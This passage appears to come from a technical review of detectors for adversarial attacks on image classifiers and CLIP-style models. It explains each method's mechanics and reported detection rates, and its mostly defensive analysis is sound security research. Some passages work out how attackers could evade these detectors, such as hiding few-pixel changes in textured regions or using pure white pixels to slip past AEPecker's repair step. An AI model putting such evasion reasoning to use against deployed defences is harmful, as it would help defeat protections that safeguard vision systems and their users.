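Zuo and colleagues tested how well median filtering undoes real attacks. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of two attacks, both of which had fooled their classifier every time. Filtering restored the correct label for 79.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 85.3% of the JSMA images. Compression by singular value decomposition, which discards fine detail across the whole image, did so for at most 44.5% and 27.4%, respectively.

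Texture makes the spike harder to find. Below, an attacker has raised the centre of a gravel-like patch from 120 to 200:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 30 & 210 & 90\\ 180 & 200 & 60\\ 140 & 20 & 230 \end{pmatrix}$$

The median is now 140, so the filter changes the centre pixel by only 60. The untouched pixels with values of 20 and 230 are further from the median than the attacked one. A threshold low enough to catch this edit would also flag many clean gravel pixels.

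*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) proposes placing few-pixel changes in high-variance regions to make them harder to recognise. These attacks succeeded against 50–70% of images on standard models, less often than the usual attacks. These rates measure how often the classifier was fooled and don't show how often a detector would miss the change. Still, the arithmetic above suggests that an attacker who accepts a lower success rate can weaken the signal that local tests rely on.

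### The 2018 Siamese-network detector

Zuo and colleagues' own detector, AEPecker, repairs an image and then compares the repaired copy with the original:

1. Mark colour values that are extremely low or high, for instance below 0.2 or above 0.8. Spare a high value if the pixel's other two colours are also above 0.7, because such pixels are often sky or other bright parts of a scene.
2. Unmark large connected regions, since the attacks mostly change small, isolated spots.
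3. Fill in the remaining marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.
4. Pass the original and the repaired copy through two identical small neural networks with shared weights (a Siamese network), and measure the distance $D$ between their outputs. A large distance indicates an attack.

Training uses a loss that pulls clean pairs together and pushes adversarial pairs apart:

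$$(1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-D)^2$$

$Y$ is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an adversarial one, and $m$ is the distance beyond which an adversarial pair has zero loss. With $m = 1$, a distance of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02 for a clean pair and 0.32 for an adversarial pair.

For each dataset and attack, Zuo and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images and tested on 1,000 of each. They used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly and adversarial images from successful attacks.

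| Dataset | Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner ($\ell_0$) | 97.1% | 5.5% |
| MNIST | JSMA | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner ($\ell_0$) | 99.5% | 0.7% |

A single CIFAR-10 detector trained on both attacks detected 99.5% of JSMA images and 98.4% of Carlini-Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 2.0%. Feature squeezing detected 83.7% of JSMA images and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 4.9%. AEPecker took about half a millisecond per CIFAR-10 image.

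The detector also seemed to transfer between attacks. When trained on JSMA alone, it caught 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner images, more than the version trained on Carlini-Wagner. However, the paper gives no false positive rate for the transfer test, so a looser threshold might explain the higher detection rate.

Inpainting matters less than one might expect. When Zuo and colleagues instead reduced the number of colour levels, which leaves the extreme pixels visible, the detector still caught more than 99% of both attacks at a false positive rate of 2.1%. They attribute this to the Siamese network. That is plausible, but the network may then be using something other than the removal of extreme pixels, and the experiment doesn't identify what.

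The rule that spares bright pixels partly solves the star problem, but it leaves pure white attack pixels unmarked along with white stars. If the repair changes nothing in the image, the two networks receive identical inputs and $D$ is exactly zero, the score least indicative of an attack. Zuo and colleagues didn't test an attack restricted to white pixels.

The paper tests one detector-aware attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attack applied the inpainting step to each intermediate image and, if the repaired image no longer fooled the classifier, tried again, up to ten times. Seven of the 100 images evaded detection. The attack's objective didn't include the Siamese network's score, so 7% is a lower bound on the evasion rate an informed attacker could achieve. The paper leaves attacks with modified objectives to future work.

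### ADNet and the attacks on one to five pixels

Zuo and colleagues did not cap their attacks at five pixels, but Shah, Bougre and colleagues (2020) focus on attacks that change about one to five. Their Adversarial Detection Network (ADNet), described in *Efficient Detection of Pixel-Level Adversarial Attacks*, is meant to protect a robot's vision system from these attacks. According to the abstract, ADNet recognises adversarial images by their "peculiar activation signals", and the system rejects the images it flags.

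Shah and colleagues tested ADNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and describe its detection as effective. The abstract gives no TPR, FPR or AUC, and it omits the network's architecture, the training data, the attack algorithm and the running time. It also doesn't specify whether the activations belong to the classifier under attack or to ADNet itself. This matters for efficiency because reading activations the classifier has already computed takes less computation than running a second large network. The abstract alone doesn't provide enough information to check whether ADNet is "effective" or "efficient", or to rank it against AEPecker.

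The abstract calls ADNet the first technique to detect adversarial pixels in images "for the robotic systems". The claim depends on that qualifier, because Zuo and colleagues had detected $\ell_0$ examples two years earlier, also on CIFAR-10, though not with attacks limited to one to five pixels. ADNet's three test sets contain ordinary objects and clothing rather than pictures from a robot's camera, so "robotic" describes the intended use more than what was tested.

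Shah and colleagues' detector shares its name with another one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists a 2022 paper by X. Zhang and Y. Wang on an "Adnet" that uses steganalysis and attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) describes that detector as a response to attacks whose changes are often hidden in highly textured regions, and notes that it does better on adversarial images than on clean ones. Those results can't supply the details missing from Shah and colleagues' abstract.

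### Sparse-PGD and verdicts on batches

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on Sparse-PGD, a version of PGD that limits the number of pixels it can change. USAD compares the activations of a batch of images with those of clean images. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and let the attack change up to 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels, or roughly 1% to 10% of the image. They measured power, the share of adversarial batches that the test flags when its false-alarm rate is set to 5%.

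Zhou and colleagues report a power of 1.000 for USAD in nearly all settings. The only drop they mention is a slight one at the tightest limit of a separate attack, which restricts the sum of all pixel changes (the $\ell_1$ measure). One of USAD's two component statistics, which measures how activations respond to added noise, was much weaker against that attack, with a power of 0.231 at an $\ell_1$ limit of 10 and 0.719 at a limit of 30. The other, which measures how widely the activations spread, had a power of 0.977 even at the limit of 10.

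These verdicts apply to whole batches, so a power of 1.000 does not mean a single-image TPR of 100%. The few-pixel experiment followed the paper's main protocol, in which every image in the batch is adversarial. Against dense PGD at 4/255, with 50 images per batch, USAD's power fell from 1.000 to 0.350 when 80% of the batch was clean. The same dilution might affect the detection of few-pixel attacks more or less strongly.

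Ten pixels is also twice ADNet's maximum of five. An attack on one pixel might shift the activations less than Sparse-PGD does, so the USAD results can't substitute for ADNet's missing detection rates.

### Larger images, faulty sensors and unfamiliar attacks

The single-image detection rates above come from images of about 1,000 pixels or fewer, and Zuo and colleagues leave ImageNet to future work. Local tests have more chances to raise a false alarm in a large image. If each neighbourhood in a clean image had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, about 1% of 32 × 32 images would be flagged, compared with about 40% of 227 × 227 images. Neighbourhoods in real photographs aren't independent, but a threshold tuned on CIFAR-10 still might not work on large photographs.

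Resizing by averaging, which can erase dense perturbations, also weakens a single-pixel change. Suppose a system shrinks a 640 × 640 photograph to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 400 pixels. An attacker who raises one pixel of the uploaded file by 155 levels changes one pixel of the classifier's input by only about 0.4 levels, so matching the usual one-pixel attack would require altering the whole block. If the system keeps one pixel from each block instead of averaging, a change to that pixel reaches the classifier undiminished. Su and colleagues resized their ImageNet images by keeping single pixels but, like Corbino, attacked the images after resizing.

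Clean images can also contain isolated wrong pixels. A camera sensor may have a pixel that is always bright or always dark, and every image from a robot with such a camera would look suspicious. The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 contains random bad pixels and would be a useful test for false alarms, but Zuo and colleagues used the ordinary version.

The attacks they chose, JSMA and the $\ell_0$ version of Carlini-Wagner, both use gradients to select pixels, so success against either is limited evidence about attacks that search differently. The one-pixel attack changed each channel by an average of 123 levels on one CIFAR-10 network. That change would raise a colour value of 60 to 183, or 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is below the cut-off of 0.8, so AEPecker's repair step could leave the value unchanged. It is unknown whether AEPecker's network would still detect the change, and an attack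 confined to textured regions might be even harder to detect.

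## Experiments that compare answers to altered copies of the image

A median filter can undo a one-pixel attack even if the defender doesn't know which pixel the attacker changed. Feature squeezing detects attacks by comparing the model's answers to the original and filtered images, and other detectors make the same comparison with different alterations.

Most of these detectors rely on the hypothesis that a mild alteration barely changes a model's answer to a clean image but disturbs its answer to an adversarial one. A photograph of a dog contains many signs of a dog, so losing a little detail should hardly matter, whereas an attack depends on a precise combination of pixel changes. All the results below come from fixed attacks.

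### Feature squeezing

The best-known version comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and keep its output probabilities.
2. Make a copy with 32 levels per colour instead of 256. This means multiplying each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 31, rounding to a whole number, and dividing by 31.
3. Make a second copy with a 2 × 2 median filter and a third with non-local means, which averages each small patch with similar patches nearby.
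4. Run the classifier on each copy and add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original ones. The total is 0 if the answers are identical and 2 if the classifier switches from certainty in one class to certainty in another.
5. Take the largest of the three totals as the score, and flag the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

Rounding to fewer levels erases most small changes, but not all. The 32 levels are about 8 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so pixel values of 100 and 102 both become 99, while 103 becomes 107.

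This invented example has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and two photographs, each showing a cat. An attacker has altered the first photograph so that the classifier labels it "dog".

| Version | Attacked image: cat, dog, ship | Distance | Clean image: cat, dog, ship | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | |
| 32 levels | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.00 |
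| Median filter | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Non-local means | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.08 |

The attacked image scores 1.50 and the clean one 0.24, so the detector flags only the attacked image at the CIFAR-10 threshold of about 1.14. Taking the maximum means that one effective alteration is enough to flag an attack, which helps when the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. It also means that the most damaging alteration determines a clean image's score.

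The threshold comes from clean images alone: Xu and colleagues chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. (The experiment in the first section, which flagged a fifth of clean images, chose it to maximise accuracy instead.) They ran eleven attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images each, using half of the data to set the threshold and half for testing. The classifier was a DenseNet. At an FPR of 4.9%, the TPRs on successful attacks were:

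| Attack | TPR |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% |
| BIM | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% |
| JSMA, two versions | 83.7% and 88.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, six versions | 98.1% to 100% |

The overall TPR was 84.5%, but more than half of the attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, so a different mix of attacks could give a very different overall rate. The TPR was 98.2% at an FPR of 4.0% on MNIST, and 85.9% at an FPR of 8.3% on ImageNet.

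This is almost the reverse of the results for detection with Fourier magnitudes, which caught FGSM and BIM easily and Carlini-Wagner hardly at all. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing suits small perturbations and that FGSM and BIM make larger ones. This fits FGSM, whose perturbations had an average Euclidean length about three times that of the $\ell_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner. It fits BIM less well, because BIM's perturbations had an average length of 0.368, compared with 0.358 for one of the Carlini-Wagner attacks that the detector caught every time.

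### Compression, shuffling and noise

VisionGuard, which Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, designed for large images, alters the image by saving it as a JPEG at a quality of 92 out of 100. It compares the two sets of output probabilities, $p$ and $q$, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and keeps the smaller value. For the median-filtered copies in the example above, the scores would be 1.47 for the attacked image and 0.06 for the clean one. To set the threshold, Kantaros and colleagues plot TPR against FPR and pick the point closest to perfect detection. Setting the threshold this way requires adversarial images, even though the detector has no model to train.

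On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier, the AUC was 89.7–99.8% for FGSM, 94.5–98.7% for PGD and 85.6–97.9% for Carlini-Wagner, depending on the attack's settings. Larger FGSM perturbations were easier to detect on ImageNet but harder on CIFAR-10, where the AUC fell from 84.1% to 76.9% as the perturbation budget rose from 0.01 to 0.2. The paper reports no TPR at a stated FPR.

ShuffleDetect, published by Chitic, Topal and Leprévost in 2023, cuts the image into square patches and rearranges them at random several times. It flags the image if the proportion of arrangements that change the classifier's label is above a threshold. The detector has no model to train. Shuffling destroys the outlines of objects but keeps textures such as fur and feathers intact within each patch, so the method depends on the classifier recognising clean images largely from local texture. The experiments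 used ImageNet classifiers, and a 32 × 32 image would leave much less texture in each patch.

PASA adds random noise. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, measure two changes between the original and the noisy copy. The first is the change in the logits, the scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. The second is the change in an attribution map, which gives each pixel value a share of the credit for the classifier's answer. They compute this map with integrated gradients:

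$$IG_i = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(u + \alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the classifier's score for a class, and $u$ is a baseline image, such as a black one. The formula averages the score's sensitivity to pixel $i$ along the path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. If the score were $2x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline zero, an image with pixel values 3 and 4 would have attributions of 6 and 4, which add up to its score of 10.

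PASA sets the thresholds for both changes using clean images, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level by trying several and keeping the one that detected attacks best. Tuning PASA therefore requires adversarial examples, even though the paper calls it unsupervised.

The paper is also inconsistent about how to combine the two measurements. The rule in one passage is to reject an image if either measurement fails its test, while the rule in another is to accept it if either one passes. If each test flagged 5% of clean images independently, the first rule would give a false positive rate of 9.75% and the second 0.25%. The two measurements are related, so the real gap is probably smaller, but anyone implementing PASA would have to choose a rule before setting the thresholds.

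### Clean images near a decision boundary

If a classifier gives a clean image 52% for "cat" and 45% for "dog", almost any alteration may change the label. This is a problem for detectors that count label changes, such as ShuffleDetect.

Feature squeezing is less exposed, because its score depends on how much probability moves. If the example's median-filtered copy has probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the label changes but the distance is only 0.44. Even if the classifier became certain of "dog", the distance would be 2 × (1 − 0.45) = 1.10, still under the threshold of 1.14. The detector can miss weak attacks for the same reason. If an attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 45%, restoring complete certainty in that class also produces a distance of only 1.10. This may partly explain why the TPR was only 77.4% for DeepFool, which stops at the nearest boundary.

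The classifier's output must therefore change a great deal on the clean images that feature squeezing does flag. With the 2 × 2 median filter alone, Xu and colleagues needed a threshold of 1.13 to keep the FPR at 5% on CIFAR-10. This means that for about one clean image in twenty, more than half of the probability moved between classes after a filter that most people would consider mild. The filter also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

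Some experiments leave out the clean images most likely to cause false alarms. Bhusal and colleagues test only on clean images that the classifier labels correctly. Kantaros and colleagues count misclassified clean images as positives, along with attacked images on which the attack failed. Their ResNet-50 misclassifies about 27% of clean ImageNet photographs, so the reported AUC partly measures how well VisionGuard finds ordinary mistakes. Finding those mistakes could be useful to an operator, but it is a different task from detecting tampering. An FPR from this test would be too low for a system whose users all expect their photographs to be accepted.

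### High-confidence adversarial examples

An attack that continues after the label has changed can push an image far past the decision boundary. A small alteration may then be too weak to move it back across.

Bhusal and colleagues tested both their own detector and feature squeezing on PGD attacks of increasing strength. These are the results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images per test:

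| PGD budget | Feature squeezing AUC | PASA AUC | PASA TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25% | 83% | 25.2% |
| 16/255 | 16% | 93% | 61.0% |
| 32/255 | 13% | 98% | 95.2% |
| 64/255 | 16% | 98% | 100% |

An AUC of 25% means that the answers to clean images usually changed more than the answers to adversarial ones, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. The same happened with PGD on ImageNet, where feature squeezing had an AUC of 11–29% on a ResNet. On VGG, another CIFAR-10 network, its AUC was 52–62%, so the effect depends on the classifier as well as the attack.

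PASA does better partly because it uses the reversed pattern. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its measurements change more for clean images than for adversarial ones, so a small change is a sign of an attack. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean images lie close to decision boundaries, so noise disturbs them, while strong adversarial images lie far from any boundary. PASA also adds strong noise, which probably matters. The noise's standard deviation is 15% of the image's brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet, or 38 and 89 levels for an image that uses the full scale from 0 to 255.

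On MNIST, the answers change more for adversarial images, as is usual. An operator therefore has to check which direction applies to each dataset and classifier. Flagging both unusually small and unusually large changes would cover both cases, but the two tests would have to share the allowance for false alarms, and an adversarial image with an average amount of change would still go undetected.

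The weaker attacks remain difficult for PASA. At 8/255, the budget in many current experiments, its AUC on PGD was 83%, but its TPR was only 12.8% at 1% FPR. For an $\ell_2$ version of PGD, the AUC was 59%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet and a budget of 8/255, there was an unexplained gap between the AUC for PGD (97%) and for BIM (37%). The two attacks differ mainly in PGD's random start and the number of steps (40 for PGD and 10 for BIM). The size of the gap suggests that an attack's settings affect detection at least as much as the choice of attack.

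### Alterations that erase useful detail

A stronger alteration removes more of the attack but also more of what the classifier needs. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing each alteration separately and setting its threshold for an FPR of about 5%. On CIFAR-10:

| Alteration | Threshold | TPR over all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 colour levels | 0.33 | 30.9% |
| 16 colour levels | 0.79 | 44.6% |
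| 8 colour levels | 1.78 | 40.9% |
| 2 colour levels | 2.00 | 1.3% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.13 | 83.6% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 1.94 | 48.6% |

With two levels per colour, many clean photographs change so much that the threshold has to be almost the maximum possible distance, and the detector catches almost no attacks. The same reduction works very well on MNIST because the digits are already nearly black and white. The answers for clean images barely change, so the threshold can be as low as 0.0005, and the TPR is 90.3%.

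JPEG compression also works best at an intermediate strength. A quality of 92 gave a higher AUC than 75 or 98 for all ten attack settings that Kantaros and colleagues tried on ImageNet. For FGSM with a budget of 0.2, the AUCs were 91.0% at quality 75, 99.8% at 92 and 82.2% at 98. But the best quality may depend on the classifier or the image size, and a quality chosen on the test attacks will look somewhat better than one chosen beforehand.

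### BEYOND and a second encoder

The detectors so far run the altered copies through the classifier under attack. BEYOND, from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* by He, Yang and colleagues (2022), uses a separate encoder instead. Self-supervised training gives this encoder similar outputs for different crops and colour variations of the same image, without using class labels. The detector then works in three steps:

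1. Make many altered copies of the incoming image, with random crops, colour changes and similar operations.
2. Use the encoder, with a small classification layer attached, to label each copy. Count how many of these labels match the protected classifier's label for the original image.
3. Compare the encoder's output for the original with its output for each copy, using cosine similarity (1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular). Count how many copies are similar enough.

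If either count is too low, the detector flags the image. BEYOND sets the thresholds using clean images, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

Suppose a fixed attack makes the protected classifier label a photograph of a cat "dog". The attacker ignored the encoder, so the encoder may still label most of the copies "cat", and BEYOND can detect the attack from this mismatch even if the protected classifier is extremely confident. BEYOND can thus avoid the problem in the PGD experiments above. However, it is then partly testing whether two networks agree, and they can also disagree about a clean photograph that is hard to classify. The section on detector-aware attacks covers attackers who target both networks.

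### Response profiles in a vision-language model

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents a detector that does not fix in advance whether a large or a small change is suspicious. It protects CLIP-style models, which convert images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs have similar vectors. Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The attacks change these comparisons to produce the wrong class.

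The detector compares the image with 70 other, more general texts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It summarises the similarity scores in 43 numbers. Most describe the average, spread and strength of the scores in each group. Others measure whether related texts get similar scores and how far the scores are from those of typical clean images.

Only two of the detector's 43 numbers use altered copies of the image. The detector makes three copies, with alterations such as a small shift, a mild blur or a change in contrast, and runs each through the image encoder. One number is the average cosine similarity between the original's image vector and those of the copies. The other is the average distance between the original's list of 70 text similarities and the copies' lists. A small neural network must be trained on clean and adversarial images to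 learn which combinations of the 43 numbers indicate an attack.

To find out how much each group of numbers contributes, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained several versions on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255:

| Numbers used | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Text groups only | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| Text groups and related texts | 96.7% | 84.0% |
| Text groups, related texts and altered copies | 98.6% | 92.2% |
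| All 43 | 98.7% | 92.9% |

Adding the altered copies to the second version cut the share of missed attacks from 16.0% to 7.8%. That is a large benefit from two numbers, though computing them takes three extra passes through the encoder. Because the detector already catches most of these attacks without the altered copies, this experiment supports using the copies alongside other evidence more than using them on their own.

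The versions above were trained and tested on the same attack. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on PGD alone and tested on four other attacks, the AUC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8% across three datasets and three encoders. For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 with one of the encoders, the AUC fell from 99.6% with same-attack training to 90.4%. They don't report the TPR at a low FPR for these four attacks, and it could be low even with an AUC near 90%.

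They also compared the 43-number detector with a much simpler one that uses only the highest class probability, with no additional texts or altered copies. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same encoder, the simpler detector did better on four of the five attacks, including PGD (99.4% against 98.2%). On STL-10, another set of small photographs, its AUC on PGD was only 67.4%, compared with 98.0% for the 43-number detector. The classifier's confidence alone can thus reveal an attack on some datasets, but an operator would have to test this on their own images before relying on it.

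## Experiments that read the classifier's internal activations

The detectors in the previous section mostly compared the classifier's final answers. An attack that makes the final answer wrong and very confident can still leave unusual values in earlier layers, and a detector attached to the classifier can read those values as the classifier computes them. All the results below, except those for GraphRectify, come from fixed attacks.

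### How a small pixel change grows

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a unit takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of either 0.05 or −0.05. If random noise moves each value up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.09. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one, by the same 8/255. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction, and it moves by 4.8.

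In most image classifiers, each unit in the first layer reads only a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which is 27 values. If an attacker changes all 27 so that they push the unit's sum in the same direction, the sum moves only about five times as far as it typically does under random noise of the same size. But the attacker can choose the pixel changes so that the shifts in the first layer also add up in the second, and so on. A change that nobody can see in the pixels can therefore become large enough by the last layer to change the label.

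### Detectors from 2017 and 2018

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a small second network to an inner layer of a classifier. This network receives the layer's activations and learns from labelled examples to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Because it must be trained on adversarial images, it may fail on attacks missing from the training data. Yun and colleagues point out this limitation for many detectors of this kind.

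Other early methods compare the image with stored examples. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel published one of these, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), in 2018. At each layer, it finds the stored images whose activations are closest to those of the new image. If the classifier labels the image "dog" but the nearest neighbours in several layers are cats, the label is suspicious.

Xingjun Ma and colleagues (2018) estimated the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around each image's activations, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with search distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples the number. Adversarial images tend to have different LID values from clean ones, so they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart.

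These methods did poorly in the comparison by Yun and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, DkNN had an AUC of 51% on PGD and 52% on AutoAttack, barely above guessing. On ImageNet, LID had an AUC of 98.1% on PGD when its training data included the attack used in the test, but only 52.6% when it didn't.

### RLT and the few large shifts

Yun and colleagues looked for a trace that doesn't depend on having examples of the attack. They first measured where in the network the change grows. Write $z_k(x)$ for the activations of layer $k$, a list of $D_k$ numbers, with the image itself as layer 0. For a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, the average squared change at layer $k$, and its growth over the next step, are

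$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the changes at five successive layers were 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.040 and 0.050, the growth factors would be about 2, 1, 20 and 1.25. The third step would account for 82% of their total.

The measurements covered all twelve combinations of three datasets and four networks. For comparison, the researchers cropped clean images, flipped them or added random noise. They set a limit for each step at three standard deviations above the average growth for these harmless changes. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. The share was 99.9% for PGD but about 76% for Carlini-Wagner. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total for attacked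 images, hence the name "A Few Large Shifts".

Crops and flips are a rather easy comparison because they change the pixel values greatly from the start. $A_k$ is a ratio, so any later growth looks small relative to that initial change. Random noise is a fairer comparison because, like an adversarial perturbation, it can start small.

A working detector can't compute $A_k$ because it doesn't have the clean original. The RLT detector therefore measures two indirect signs of the same growth and combines them into one score.

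Recovery testing (RT) checks whether the layers agree with each other. For each inner layer from a chosen starting point onwards, the defender trains a small network on clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last inner layer, $L$. The error at layer $k$ is the squared distance between the real and reconstructed activations:

$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|_2^2.$$

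The score uses both the average size of the errors and how concentrated they are in a few layers. With $m$ reconstructed layers,

$$RT(x) = \big(\log m - H(\sigma(e))\big)\cdot \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k e_k(x)\Big).$$

The softmax function $\sigma$ turns the errors into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy $H$ is highest when all the shares are equal. The first factor is therefore zero for equal errors and largest when a single layer has nearly all of the share. Here are two invented images with four reconstructed layers each:

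| Image | Errors | First factor | Log of average error | RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Attacked | 1, 1, 5, 1 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

If the average error is below 1, its logarithm in the RT formula is negative, so concentrating the errors in one layer lowers RT instead of raising it. RT can also miss an attack that changes an inner layer and the last layer in matching ways. If a photograph of a cat produces activations in both layers that look like those for an ordinary dog, the reconstruction will be accurate.

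RT cannot check the final step, from the last inner layer to the class scores, because there is no later layer to reconstruct from. Logit-layer testing (LT) covers this step by altering the image, as the detectors in the previous section do. Here, the alterations are a few matrices that the defender trains on clean images. Each begins as the identity, which leaves the image as it is. Training then adjusts it until it disturbs the inner activations of clean images while leaving their class probabilities nearly unchanged. For one such alteration,

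$$LT(x) = \log\big(H(p)\,\Delta\ell + \varepsilon\big) - \log\big(\Delta z + \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities for the unaltered image, and $\Delta z$ is the average squared change in the internal activations. $\Delta\ell$ is the squared distance between complete certainty in the original label and the probabilities for the altered copy. With two classes, $\Delta\ell$ is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ if the copy keeps the original label at 90%, and 1.28 if that probability falls to 20%. LT is high when the output changes a lot relative to the internal activations. With several alterations, the detector averages the results.

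LT depends on both the entropy factor $H(p)$ and the division by $\Delta z$. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for detecting AutoAttack fell from 99.6% to 57.1% without the entropy factor and to 50.0% without the division.

RT and LT have different scales, so RLT first compares each with its values on a separate set of clean images. It finds the share of clean images that score lower, converts this share to a position on the standard bell curve, and adds the squares:

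$$RLT(x) = \big[\Phi^{-1}(F_{RT}(RT(x)))\big]^2 + \big[\Phi^{-1}(F_{LT}(LT(x)))\big]^2.$$

Suppose an image's LT is exactly typical, which contributes 0, and its RT is higher than that of 97.5% of clean images, or 1.96 standard deviations above typical. Its RLT is then 1.96² = 3.84. If RT and LT were independent on clean images, a 5% FPR would require a threshold of about 6.0, so the detector would not flag the image. If its RT were higher than that of 99.5% of clean images, RLT would be 6.6 and the detector would flag it. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores raise RLT as much as unusually high ones, so RLT can still detect an attack that lowers RT. The defender sets the actual threshold by applying the sorting rule from the first section to another set of clean images.

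### RLT's results on fixed attacks

Yun and colleagues compared RLT with several older detectors on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-110 classifier. These included BEYOND, which relies on a second encoder and many altered copies of the image, and LNG, which places the image in a graph with its nearest reference images. The table shows AUCs on attacks absent from the detectors' training. FGSM had a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and the other two attacks had 8/255.

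| Detector | FGSM | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 61.55% | 52.12% | 59.46% |
| LNG | 98.51% | 58.47% | 94.71% |
| BEYOND | 98.89% | 99.16% | 99.27% |
| RT alone | 99.93% | 99.99% | 85.38% |
| LT alone | 97.50% | 99.60% | 97.47% |
| RLT | 99.85% | 99.99% | 95.95% |

RLT did slightly better than BEYOND on FGSM and AutoAttack but clearly worse on Square. RT detects little in Square's random patches, and adding it to LT gives a worse score than LT alone. Square simulates an attacker who has access only to the classifier's scores, so an operator who expected such attackers would do better with LT or BEYOND.

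RLT's 99.99% AUC on AutoAttack conflicts with another table for the same dataset, network and budget, which gives a TPR of 88.86% at 5% FPR and only 93.87% at 50% FPR. Those rates limit the AUC to about 97%, even if the detector caught every remaining attack just above 50% FPR. The 99.99% must come from a different run or different settings. The measured rates are the more cautious guide for an operator, since they imply that the detector misses about one in nine AutoAttack images at 5% FPR.

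On ImageNet, the classifier was a DenseNet-121. LID and LNG had an advantage here, because their training included the test attacks:

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 99.24% | 98.09% | 58.83% |
| LNG | 99.53% | 98.42% | 86.05% |
| BEYOND | 97.59% | 96.26% | 95.46% |
| RLT | 97.60% | 99.99% | 91.19% |

RLT had the best result on PGD, tied with BEYOND on FGSM, and was four points behind BEYOND on Carlini-Wagner. RLT, which combines RT and LT, did worse on Carlini-Wagner than either RT alone (92.18%) or LT alone (94.06%).

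When Yun and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, RT's AUC generally increased while LT's often fell. A larger perturbation leaves more disagreement between layers, but it may also push the image so far past the decision boundary that LT's mild alterations no longer affect the classifier's answer. PGD had the same effect on feature squeezing.

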